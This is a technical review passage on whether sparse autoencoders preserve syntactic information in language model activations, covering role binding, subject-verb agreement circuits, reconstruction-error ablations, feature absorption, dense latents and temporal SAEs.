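"The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words with the roles exchanged. A sentence's vector has to bind each word to its role to distinguish them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test a specific account of this binding. Each word has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Multiplying every coordinate of f by every coordinate of r gives the representation of a word-role pair. Summing these representations over all the pairs in a sentence and applying a linear map gives the sentence's vector.

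The test sentences had the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For language models, the vector came from the final full stop. The account explained more than 60% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and more than 90% in three models designed to produce sentence vectors.

Zhang and McCoy also trained TopK SAEs on these vectors. They scored latents against pairs such as "actor as subject" by the probability that a latent has a higher value on a sentence with the pair than on one without it. The SAEs explained at least 97% of the variance, and their latents scored 94–98% for the three language models and 73–93% for the others.

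These scores don't establish that the latents represent roles. With 77 occupations, "actor" is the object in only about one in 77 of the sentences where it isn't the subject. A latent that responded to "actor" in either role would therefore score above 99% if the comparison sentences were a random sample. Comparing only sentences that contain "actor", as subject in some and object in others, would test whether the latent binds the word to its role. Even then, the subject is always the second word in a fixed template, so the latent could be responding to position instead of role. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work.

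Their account does suggest a reason for fragmentation. An SAE can add directions but can't multiply them, so it can't bind an "actor" latent to a "subject" latent and may need a separate latent for each combination. For 5,000 nouns and 40 relations, that would be 200,000 latents. Training on ordinary text would probably produce latents for the common combinations and leave some of the rare ones in the error.

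### Tree scores and grammatical behaviour

Even a clear loss of UUAS in the reconstruction might have little effect on a model's grammar. Agarwal and colleagues compared probe scores with accuracy on the BLiMP benchmark in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and the model should give the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Structural-probe UUAS explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

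Looking at the links that matter for each pair, such as the link between subject and verb for subject–verb agreement, didn't help much. The probe's success or failure at finding the link matched the model's success or failure at choosing the right sentence in only 40–60% of cases, depending on the model. The structural probe did predict accuracy on one of the 13 types of phenomenon, how words like "herself" agree with the noun they refer to. But the GloVe probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, was also strongly correlated with accuracy on one of the benchmark's other tasks, so Agarwal and colleagues treat isolated correlations with caution.

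*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a method for adding parse-tree information to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. UUAS rose, mainly in the lower and upper layers, as did performance on BLiMP and on CoLA, which tests judgments of whether sentences are acceptable. This may be a better guide to the effects of SAE reconstruction than comparisons between different models, because an SAE also changes the activations of a single model. But the added training could have improved UUAS and grammar scores separately.

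To find out whether a model needs information in the error to predict "open" rather than "opens" after "the keys to the cabinet", researchers have to run the model with the error removed and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two verbs.

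## Interventions on the error in subject-verb agreement circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) removed SAE errors from a small language model while it chose between singular and plural verbs. Removing them from the residual stream badly damaged the model's agreement. Agreement therefore depends on the error, but there are several possible reasons. The error could contain the subject's number or information about which noun is the subject. It could also contain neither, and only cancel mistakes in the reconstruction so that later layers receive activations in their normal range.

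### How a sparse feature circuit is built

A circuit is a part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for the circuits responsible for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which copies information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the output of each sublayer and one on the residual stream after each layer.

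Since x = x̂ + e, rewriting every activation as latents plus an error doesn't change the model's output. Each latent at each token is then one component, or node, of the model, as is each error vector. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance, depending on the SAE.

The test sentences come in pairs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like". The model should continue the first with "does" and the second with "do". Let m be the log-probability of "do" minus that of "does". To measure how much a node matters, we run the model on the singular sentence but give the node the value it has in the plural one. The change in m is the node's indirect effect:

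IE = m(singular sentence, node set to its plural value) − m(singular sentence)

A node with the same value in both sentences has an indirect effect of zero.

Running the model again for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They multiplied the gradient of m with respect to the node by the difference between the node's two values. To make this more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten steps between those values, a method called integrated gradients. Hanna and Mueller's garden-path study ranked latents in a similar way. The gradient and the difference are single numbers for a latent, but for an error node in Pythia-70M each is a vector with 512 coordinates, and the estimate is their dot product.

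The circuit C consists of all nodes whose estimated effect is above a chosen threshold. To test it, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average value at that position in the sentence, which is called mean ablation. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m(C) is the average preference for the correct verb with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the average for the full model, and m(∅) is the average with every node ablated. If m(C) is 1.6, m(M) is 3.0 and m(∅) is 0.2, the faithfulness is (1.6 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or 0.5.

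### What happens without the error nodes

Marks and colleagues used four agreement tasks:

| Task | Example | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

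They measured faithfulness from layer 2 onward, because earlier layers mostly respond to specific words, and the evaluation sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuits. When circuits could include error nodes, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair, because errors are "high-dimensional and coarse-grained". One error node counts the same as one latent but contains 512 numbers. They therefore tested the circuits again without error nodes. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did limited damage. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness any circuit could reach.

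We should expect residual-stream errors to matter more than attention or MLP errors, even if each contains little number information. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs everything earlier layers have written, whereas an attention or MLP SAE reconstructs only what one sublayer adds. The losses also accumulate, because each SAE receives an activation that is already missing the errors from earlier layers. If every reconstruction kept 90% of a number coordinate and no layer restored it, only 43% would remain after eight reconstructions.

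The error nodes can't produce agreement by themselves either. When Marks and colleagues kept all of them and ablated only a few nodes of the circuit, performance disappeared. This is evidence against the strongest version of the first hypothesis, that the error contains everything the model needs for agreement. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect with better SAEs. They give no figures, but this suggests that some of the error's importance comes from the quality of the SAE.

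For agreement across a relative clause, a high threshold gave a circuit of 86 nodes, which is small enough to read but leaves out most of the behaviour (its faithfulness is 0.21). The nodes form two pathways. In one, latents detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, latents that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help to move the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase. The circuit for agreement across prepositional phrases overlaps heavily with this one, so Pythia-70M handles the two structures in much the same way.

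*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis using relevance patching to estimate effects. This method replaces the gradient with coefficients from a modified backward pass, which treats attention weights and some other quantities as constants. In a test on GPT-2 Large, where the model had to identify who receives an object, relevance patching's estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for plain gradients.

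Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got the same result using relevance patching on three of the four agreement tasks (all but the simple one). About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, and removing residual-stream errors reduced performance far more than removing attention and MLP errors. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the rest of the circuit was chosen. But both studies used the same model and SAEs, so any fault in those SAEs would affect both.

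### Restoring agreement in Gemma 2 2B

The 2025 project that compared probes trained with AdamW and logistic regression also studied error nodes in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. It used the public Gemma Scope SAEs and examined agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb should be plural.

The researchers first found a problem with average faithfulness, which is that a sentence's score can become very large when the full model hardly prefers either verb, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, with preferences of 0.3 for the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 0.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3. They therefore kept only the 16,433 sentences, out of 50,538, on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this lowered average faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit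 worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

As in Pythia-70M, ablating the residual-stream errors did much more damage than ablating the attention and MLP errors. The most important error nodes were at the last word of the clause, "hate" in the example. Attention moves the subject's grammatical number to this word at about layer 16, and a latent for plural subjects appears at layer 18. Error nodes in successive layers influenced one another more strongly than they influenced nearby latents. This looked to the researchers like a single computation continuing through the errors.

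To test this, they replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to the values they would have had without the ablation. If the errors matter only because they help produce the plural-subject latent, restoring that latent should bring agreement back.

| Change at the last word | Faithfulness |
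|---|---|
| Errors averaged in all but the last two layers | 0.13 |
| The same, with the top 25 latents restored in layers 18 and 19 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Errors set to zero instead, with the top 100 latents restored in layers 16 to 19 | 1.0 |
| Errors averaged in layers 11 to 18 only | 0.3 |

No single latent was enough to recover the behaviour, but a group of about 25 recovered most of it. Restoring latents in layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect. So in Gemma 2 2B, much of the information needed to choose the verb is in the latents by layers 18 and 19, spread over a few dozen of them. At least for grammatical number and at those layers, this fits the hypothesis that syntactic information is scattered across latents better than the hypothesis that it is lost.

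The restoration can't show what the earlier errors contained, because restoring a latent for "plural subject" gives the model the subject's number regardless of why it had failed to compute it. The errors might have contained the number, or removing them might have distorted the activations so much that later layers could no longer compute it.

When the researchers ablated errors from the first layer upward, faithfulness declined gradually as they included more layers, apart from a sharp drop at layer 18. It reached zero only when the ablation included late layers. Ablating the errors in eight neighbouring layers lowered faithfulness more than ablating groups of latents with larger estimated effects. The researchers treat all these comparisons cautiously because other parts of a model can partly compensate for an ablated component.

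### Missing information or an activation out of range

The researchers favor cross-layer superposition as an explanation, in which a model builds one feature over several layers. Each layer would add part of "plural subject" to the residual stream, and the SAEs would learn only the finished version, leaving the partial versions in the errors of the earlier layers. To look for these partial versions, the researchers tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents each have a direction in every layer, but many of its latents never became active and its reconstructions were poor. They also think the errors might contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older duplicates of features that the SAEs did learn.

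One objection, based on Engels and colleagues' division of the error into linear and nonlinear parts, is that the error may contain no useful information about grammatical number. If the benefit comes from the nonlinear part, the error may only keep activations in the range that later layers normally receive. If it comes from the linear part, one suggestion is that the error could contain intermediate results that occupy several dimensions but are small. An SAE would gain little by representing them, which is the slot argument applied to the steps of a computation.

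The researchers replied that moving a single error node from the plural sentence to the singular one makes the model favour the plural verb. An error that only kept activations in range should not favour one verb. The critic agreed that this weakens the objection, though both explanations could be partly true.

For small changes, the effect of swapping an activation is the sum of the effects of swapping its reconstruction and its error. If swapping the error favours the plural verb, the reconstruction must understate the difference between singular and plural. This would happen if the SAE dropped the number coordinate or only shrank it. In the circuit for Gemma 2 2B, one error node, at layer 24, had the opposite effect, as if the reconstruction there overstated the difference.

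Some of the nonlinear part comes from latents switching on and off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one latent at a time to zero in Pythia models and found that this changed which latents the next layer's TopK SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. On average, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for about three-quarters or more of the squared change in that SAE's code.

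Attribution graphs use gradients to predict how latents affect each other. They miss these switches because they treat the set of active latents as fixed. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, their median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts the encoder's new scores and then selects the top latents again. Its median error was 12%.

But when Li wrote the predicted latents back into the model, the margin graph was worse than the standard graph at predicting changes in subject–verb agreement. The latents that enter or leave imply a larger change in the activation than the model itself makes, so the error has to cancel the excess. If an activation moves by 0.01 along some direction and its reconstruction jumps by 0.5, the error moves by −0.49. An error node can therefore look important because it corrects a jump in the reconstruction.

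This problem should be smaller for Marks and colleagues' SAEs, because ReLU latents rise gradually from zero. In the ReLU pair that Li tested, latents crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Latents in Gemma Scope SAEs jump from zero to a positive value at a threshold, and these jumps could affect the Gemma 2 2B results.

A swap experiment could separate missing information from correction. For each layer, one would fit the linear map b on data that includes agreement sentences, then split each error e into bx and e − bx. One would then run the model on a sentence with a singular subject, replacing either bx or e − bx with the same part from a donor sentence. Some donors would have singular subjects and others plural ones.

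If the nonlinear part of the error only corrects the reconstruction, replacing it with the nonlinear part from another sentence (the donor) should do about equal damage whether the donor's subject is singular or plural, because neither replacement would cancel the reconstruction mistakes in the original sentence. If the linear part carries the subject's number, replacing it with the linear part from a plural donor should push the model toward the plural verb, and using a singular donor should not.

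That result could still be explained by shrinkage, because bx may contain a scaled-down copy of a grammatical number coordinate that x̂ also contains. To test this, one could fit a second linear map A that predicts x from x̂, then run the model on Ax̂ without adding any error. Ax̂ contains no information that x̂ lacks, so if agreement returned, the reconstruction must already have contained grammatical number at too small a scale. If agreement stayed poor but restoring bx repaired it, that would be good evidence that the error contains something the reconstruction lacks. This comparison does not appear to have been published for agreement.

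### Number in the latents

In the meantime, researchers can measure how much of the agreement process the latents capture. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, nearly all of which explained 80–90% of the variance. They also trained SAEs on the word embeddings of Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped the value of one latent between paired sentences and measured how far this moved the model's preference for singular or plural verbs toward its preference in the other sentence. Their measure combines 367 pairs of verb forms, so a latent that only affects "is" and "are" can't dominate it.

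Nearly all the number latents found in the embeddings were active on plural nouns, with singular as the default. In Pythia-70M, for sentences with a relative clause, setting one such latent to its singular value in the plural sentence moved the preference 64% of the way to singular. Setting it to its plural value in the singular sentence moved the preference only 21% of the way to plural. The main latent in Llama-3.1-8B did not show this asymmetry, moving the preference 46% of the way to singular and 69% of the way to plural.

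Pythia-70M also has different latents for plurals with different kinds of meaning. One responds mostly to words for people, such as "women" and "children", another to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and another to words from art, learning and religion. The two larger models each have one dominant latent that works in all three kinds of sentence tested.

Embedding latents show that an SAE can represent the grammatical number of a word, but not that it can represent the number of a subject. Latents in later layers come closer to representing syntax. In sentences where words separate the subject from its verb, Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes that carry the subject's number through Pythia-70M. One goes directly from the subject to the last token, and the other goes through the word after the subject, such as "that". One latent in the fifth layer's attention output affects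 the verb only when words separate the subject and verb.

Failing to find a latent for number doesn't prove that number is in the error, because the search may have missed it. In the same study, gradient screening on one type of sentence found only one of three plural latents that had strong effects when the researchers changed them directly. The screening also missed several latents in the larger models, which they found only by testing every embedding latent. Raising a latent can also change the verb even if the model doesn't use it that way. Raising one latent promoted plural verbs after a relative clause, but on ordinary sentences that latent followed the noun inside the clause instead of the main subject.

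These swaps show that some number information in the latents affects the verb. Measuring how much more is in the error would require removing the error.

### From number to the parse tree

Grammatical number may be much easier for an SAE to preserve than a syntax tree. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in Pythia-1B without SAEs, so their circuit has no reconstruction error. It contains 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, the head copies the number to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there influence the verb. Replacing these components' values with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with values from the opposite-number sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to the model's preference in that sentence.

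Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", but it worked about as well on relative clauses and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. They don't consider it the complete mechanism, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number.

Within the main head, a single direction had as much effect as the head's whole output. An SAE would need at most two opposed latents to represent that direction, and they would take up only one slot because only one would be active at a time. If the singular is the default, one latent is enough. A structural probe needs about 64 dimensions to recover a tree, so an SAE could preserve number agreement and still lose most of the distances between words. If an SAE did lose grammatical number, low variance or a faulty encoder would be a more likely cause than a shortage of slots.

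Agreement also tests only one link in a sentence's syntax tree. In "The athlete that the managers like does", it tests the link between "athlete" and "does", but not the other five links or whether the model represents "athlete" as the object of "like". The templates also make this link easier to find, because the main subject is always the second word. A model could choose the right verb after a clause or phrase by copying the number of the first noun. The Wikipedia sentences make it less likely that Pythia-1B uses such a simple rule, but Yao and colleagues' circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. The full model's remaining mistakes were all on sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb.

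When removing the error damages agreement, the kind of mistake would be more informative than the faithfulness score. Two different failures could both give a faithfulness near zero when averaged over sentences with singular and plural distractors. If the model starts to assign more probability to "do" than to "does" after "The athlete that the managers like", it still represents the number of "managers" but no longer identifies which noun is the subject. If it assigns the two verbs equal probability, it has probably lost the number information.

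Mean ablation within one template also leaves any shared structural information in the error, because every sentence for agreement across a relative clause has the same tree. It mainly removes what differs between the sentences, such as the subject's number and the particular words. In Gemma 2 2B, setting errors to zero did more damage than replacing them with their averages, while for latents the two methods differed little. The researchers took this as rough evidence that the errors contain information common to the whole task. That information could include sentence structure, but the extra damage could also have occurred because removing a constant offset pushed the activations out of range.

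Replacing each error with an average over sentences with many different syntactic trees could test whether the error contains structural information. This would remove the structural information that a single template's average preserves, while keeping the general offset. If agreement across a relative clause then fell much further than simple agreement, the error would probably contain information beyond the subject's number that helps the model find the subject.

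## Changing the sparsity level and adding a dense channel

If SAEs lose syntax because each token has too few active latents, researchers might fix this by allowing more active latents or by adding a second channel that doesn't have to be sparse. They have tried both, but mostly evaluated the results on things other than grammar.

### Sweeping the number of active latents

No published sweep of L0 seems to include scores for syntax trees or parts of speech. The closest evidence is from Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probing results improved as L0 increased. However, most of their labels weren't grammatical, and they probed latents instead of the reconstruction.

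The SAEs needed for a grammatical sweep already exist. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) lists a public set of TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from the SAEBench benchmark, each with about 16,000 latents and a k of 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640. This range suits a test of the slot argument because the 64 slots that a syntactic subspace could need are more than all the slots available at k = 40 but only a tenth of those at k = 640.

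Each of these SAEs was also saved twice, after about 30 million training tokens and after the full 300 million. If the tree score rose between the two versions at the same k, the early SAE was probably undertrained, and a shortage of slots would not explain all of its loss.

Results from the top of the range would need more caution, because an SAE with a large k can reduce its error by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them on almost every token, much as principal component analysis (PCA) does. Gao and colleagues found that their GPT-2 small SAEs began to do this at about k = 256, a third of the model's 768 dimensions, and did it clearly at k = 512. The latents also seemed noticeably less interpretable. For Gemma 2 2B, k = 640 is 28% of the model's 2,304 dimensions, not far below a third. Such an SAE would keep syntax along with nearly everything else, so a tree that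 appeared only at k = 640 would be weak evidence that a sparse code can represent it.

Raising L0 may also change what the error consists of. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend et al., 2026) used a trainable function instead of a fixed one to turn the encoder's scores into latent values, then fine-tuned the whole SAE while holding L0 constant. Reconstruction improved at every L0 tested, in three language models and for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs (Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU), and the relative improvement grew with L0. At high L0, more of the remaining error therefore seems to come from badly chosen latents or values, and less from having too few active latents. As with shrinkage, syntax that a probe finds in that error may also be present in x̂.

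### A noun latent with gaps

Probes on a few latents face a separate problem, feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on inputs that more specific latents already represent. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the term, shows that absorption can occur even when every underlying feature is linear and sparse, if the features form a hierarchy, and attributes it to training for sparsity. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops responding to dates and percentages once those have their own latents.

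The same thing could happen to nouns. Suppose a model adds a direction n to the activation of every noun and a further direction g to the word "dog", where n and g have length 1 and are at right angles. Ignoring everything else, the activation is n at "table" and n + g at "dog". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| "Noun" direction | n | n |
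| "Dog" direction | g | (n + g)/√2 |
| Active on "table" | "noun" at 1 | "noun" at 1 |
| Active on "dog" | "noun" at 1, "dog" at 1 | "dog" at 1.41 |
| L1 norm on "dog" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Error on either word | 0 | 0 |

Training favours the absorbing dictionary because it uses one fewer active latent on "dog" and has a smaller L1 norm. The encoder can turn off the "noun" latent on "dog" by subtracting the coordinate along g from the coordinate along n, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "dog" and 1 on "table".

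If a fifth of all noun tokens are words with absorbing latents, the "noun" latent will fire on only 80% of noun tokens. The reconstruction error is zero, so it can't contain the missing information. The reconstruction has a coordinate of 1 along n for both words, so a linear probe on x̂ still detects every noun. A probe on the code can also detect them if it gives the "noun" latent a weight of 1 and the "dog" latent a weight of 0.71. With thousands of absorbing latents, it would need thousands of such weights, and a probe limited to ten latents would miss many nouns.

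The blog post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* assumes that the specific feature never occurs without the general one, as with its example of an elephant, which is always an animal. Real word classes don't form such a strict hierarchy, since "drink" can be a noun or a verb. Suppose the latent for "drink" has the direction (n + g)/√2 and the word occurs as a verb, with an activation of just g. If no other latent is active, the best value for this latent is 0.71, which gives a reconstruction of 0.5n + 0.5g and an error of 0.5g − 0.5n. The reconstruction then contains half of a noun signal that shouldn't be there, and the error contains its negative. Absorption can therefore put some grammatical information in the error when a word belongs to more than one class.

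An SAE could avoid this by learning separate latents for the noun and the verb, or by not absorbing the noun direction. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, another blog post, reports that absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears alone, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. When the sizes of the features varied, the general latent sometimes fired weakly rather than not at all. Tying the encoder's weights to the decoder's prevented absorption in these toy models. In the noun example, tied weights would make the "noun" latent respond to n alone, so it would also be active on "dog".

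### Two reasons why a higher L0 could help

A higher L0 could improve a grammatical score by making slots available for dense directions. Syntax would then move from the error into x̂, and a probe on x̂ would improve. A higher L0 could also improve the score by reducing the absorption of general latents, since the slot that absorption saves on "dog" matters less when many others are available. General latents would then have fewer gaps, and a probe on a few latents would improve, but a probe on x̂ would change little because the information was already there.

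Kantamneni and colleagues didn't probe x̂, so their results can't separate these explanations. Running one probe on x̂ and another on ten latents at each of the five values of k in the SAEBench set could separate them. Absorption probably wouldn't vanish even at k = 640, since freeing one of the k active latents always helps reconstruction at least a little.

### Dense latents that SAEs already learn

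SAEs represent some dense signals. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and they tested whether such latents are an accident of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. These findings suggest that the dense latents represent something dense in the activations.

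This experiment also bears on the slot argument, because removing the dense subspace frees the slots it occupied. If many other dense directions had narrowly missed getting a slot, some of them should have appeared as new dense latents, but hardly any did. That is mild evidence against the error containing many dense signals. But layer 25 is the model's last, where many dense latents help shape its output, so a layer near the middle would be a better place to look for syntax trees. About 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and some of these regulate the confidence of its predictions. Another 20% raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

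A more direct version of the experiment would remove the structural probe's subspace from the activations and retrain the autoencoder. If this eliminated more dense latents than removing another subspace with the same rank and variance, some of the dense latents must have been representing the syntax tree.

Sun and colleagues also tried to interpret the dense latents in every layer. To find those that track position, they projected activations from 5,000 texts onto each latent's direction and correlated the results with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10. This information helps a model predict when a sentence will end, but it differs from a position in a syntax tree.

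Other dense latents respond to parts of speech, though only roughly. On 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of tagged American English, categories such as "verb" poorly predicted when a dense latent was active. A broader class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers. An opposed pair in layer 2 makes a similar split, with one latent responding to words with a lot of meaning and the other to proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

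SAEs therefore capture at least one dense grammatical distinction, between content words and function words. But an opposed pair needs only one slot, so this result gives little evidence about whether SAEs can capture a subspace that needs 64 slots.

In the middle layers, some dense latents track a text's current topic. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B toward one latent of an opposed pair as it continued a text. Another language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It answered "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% of the time when they came from other texts. The pair's direction therefore seems to stand for different topics in different texts. If a model tracked the current clause or grammatical subject this way, the latent for it would have no fixed meaning, and a search for a "subject" latent could easily miss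 it.

More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Changing the SAE's width or L0 did not remove the latents aligned with the largest principal components or add many more. This fits the slot argument, because directions with so much variance are worth a slot at any ordinary L0. Studying latents can't show how many weaker dense directions are missing, because a signal left entirely in the error has no latent.

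### A low-rank bottleneck beside the SAE

Dense signals wouldn't need slots at all if they had their own channel. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, place a linear bottleneck in parallel with the SAE. It compresses the activation to r numbers with one matrix, V, and expands them to full size with another, U. In the notation used so far, the reconstruction becomes

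x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre + UVx

The last term can take any value on every token without using an active latent. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a bottleneck with r = 24, about 1% of the model's dimensions, reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, scores improved for probes on a few latents and for a test of whether removing the latents for one label affects only that label's probe. Both improvements held for the two types of SAE tested.

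The model's predictions depend heavily on this small component. Removing it multiplied the next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same space, multiplied it by 2.8. Ablating the 787 sparse latents that align best with the component multiplied the loss by only 2.9, so sparse latents seem to represent the component redundantly.

These numbers show that the model depends on the component, but not what information the component contains. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.5. If the normal loss is above 1.7, as we'd expect for a model of this size on ordinary text, multiplying it by 7.5 makes the model worse than uniform guessing. A loss that high suggests that the later layers have stopped working properly, in which case grammar would fail along with everything else. Deng and colleagues found that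 the component consists mainly of the largest principal components and of "outlier" coordinates with unusually large values. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied may therefore account for part of the effect.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify the topic of exam questions. Removing the dense component reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while ablating 2,048 topic-related latents left it almost unchanged. This is surprising because people usually expect sparse latents to encode topics.

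Nobody appears to have tested the bottleneck for syntax. It could carry syntactic directions directly, but probably only those with high variance, and its 24 dimensions are too few for the 64 that a structural probe uses. Grammatical number, which needs only a few dimensions, could fit more easily. The bottleneck could also help indirectly by carrying signals that would otherwise take up active latents. If it replaced 24 active latents per token, an SAE with k = 40 would have as many left for everything else as an ordinary SAE with k = 64. A fair test would therefore compare tree scores on x̂ with those from an ordinary SAE that has 24 more active latents.

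Even a successful bottleneck would make syntax only partly readable. Replacing U with UR and V with R⁻¹V, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the output unchanged, so the channel's 24 individual numbers have no fixed meaning. A probe could find syntax in this channel, but a list of active latents would not show it. The subspace-aware SAEs of Dalili and Mahdavi also use multidimensional pieces, but each piece is active only on some tokens, so an interpreter can examine which tokens activate it.

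### Separating what the context predicts

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) define the dense channel differently, as the part of an activation that can be predicted from earlier tokens. They found that activations at the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one, whereas ordinary SAEs treat every token separately. The 2025 preprint calls the method Temporal Feature Analysis. The published version calls it Temporal SAE, a name that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues use for a different method.

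For the activation x_t at token t, the method first computes a predictable code p_t by attention, as a weighted average over the earlier tokens. It then encodes what is left with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step:

n_t = TopK(Dᵀ(x_t − D p_t))

x̂_t = D p_t + D n_t

D is a single dictionary for both parts. Only the new part, n_t, has to be sparse.

It's unclear which part should contain a word's place in the syntax tree. Being inside a relative clause, or having a plural subject earlier in the sentence, is predictable from context. The link between a word and its head is new when the word appears. But the attention weights depend on the current word, so attention could also pick out the head and copy information from it into the predictable part.

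The new method reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B about as well as ordinary SAEs did. Its normalised error on web text was 0.139, the same as for a BatchTopK SAE and slightly below the 0.144 for TopK. The dense channel therefore doesn't shrink the error much. If it makes syntax easier to see, it probably does so by reorganising information that ordinary SAEs also reconstruct, although errors of the same size can have different contents.

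The reorganisation itself is clear. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, then measured how closely the arrangement of tokens in each code matched the arrangement in each half, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary SAE codes scored 0.35–0.37 for the slow half and 0.54 for the fast half. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow half and 0.18 for the fast half, while the new part scored 0.19 for the slow half and 0.75 for the fast half.

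Lubana and colleagues tested syntax with garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 of these, each with an unambiguous control such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the code over the subject phrase, the verb and the object phrase, and compared the averages by cosine similarity. They reasoned that the text up to "man" doesn't settle the correct reading, so the model's activation there should contain every valid reading. The similarity between verb and subject should then be about the same in both kinds of sentence. The table shows how much each similarity differed between garden-path sentences and controls.

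| Code | Change in verb–subject similarity | Change in verb–object similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| TopK SAE | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| New part | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Predictable part | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The predictable part was the most stable for verb and subject, but for verb and object the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were at least as stable. Lubana and colleagues also grouped the words of each sentence by the similarity of their codes. The groups matched the correct reading when the codes came from the predictable part, but tended to match the misleading one when they came from ordinary SAEs.

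Treating this as evidence that ordinary SAEs lose syntax has two problems. First, at "man", the model hasn't yet seen "the boat", so it may well favour the reading in which "man" is a noun. If it does, an accurate code should differ between "the old man" and "the sailors man", and the ordinary SAEs' sensitivity would be correct. Second, a slowly changing code gives neighbouring words similar values whether or not the grammar connects them. Comparing the codes of adjacent words that are far apart in the tree, such as "store" and "was" in the sentence about the chef, would show whether the predictable part follows structure or only proximity.

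The test also uses codes, not reconstructions or errors, so it can't show that the information is missing from x̂. Hanna and Mueller found garden-path latents in ordinary SAEs, so these SAEs keep at least some of the information a model uses to choose between readings, even if comparing whole codes doesn't reveal it.
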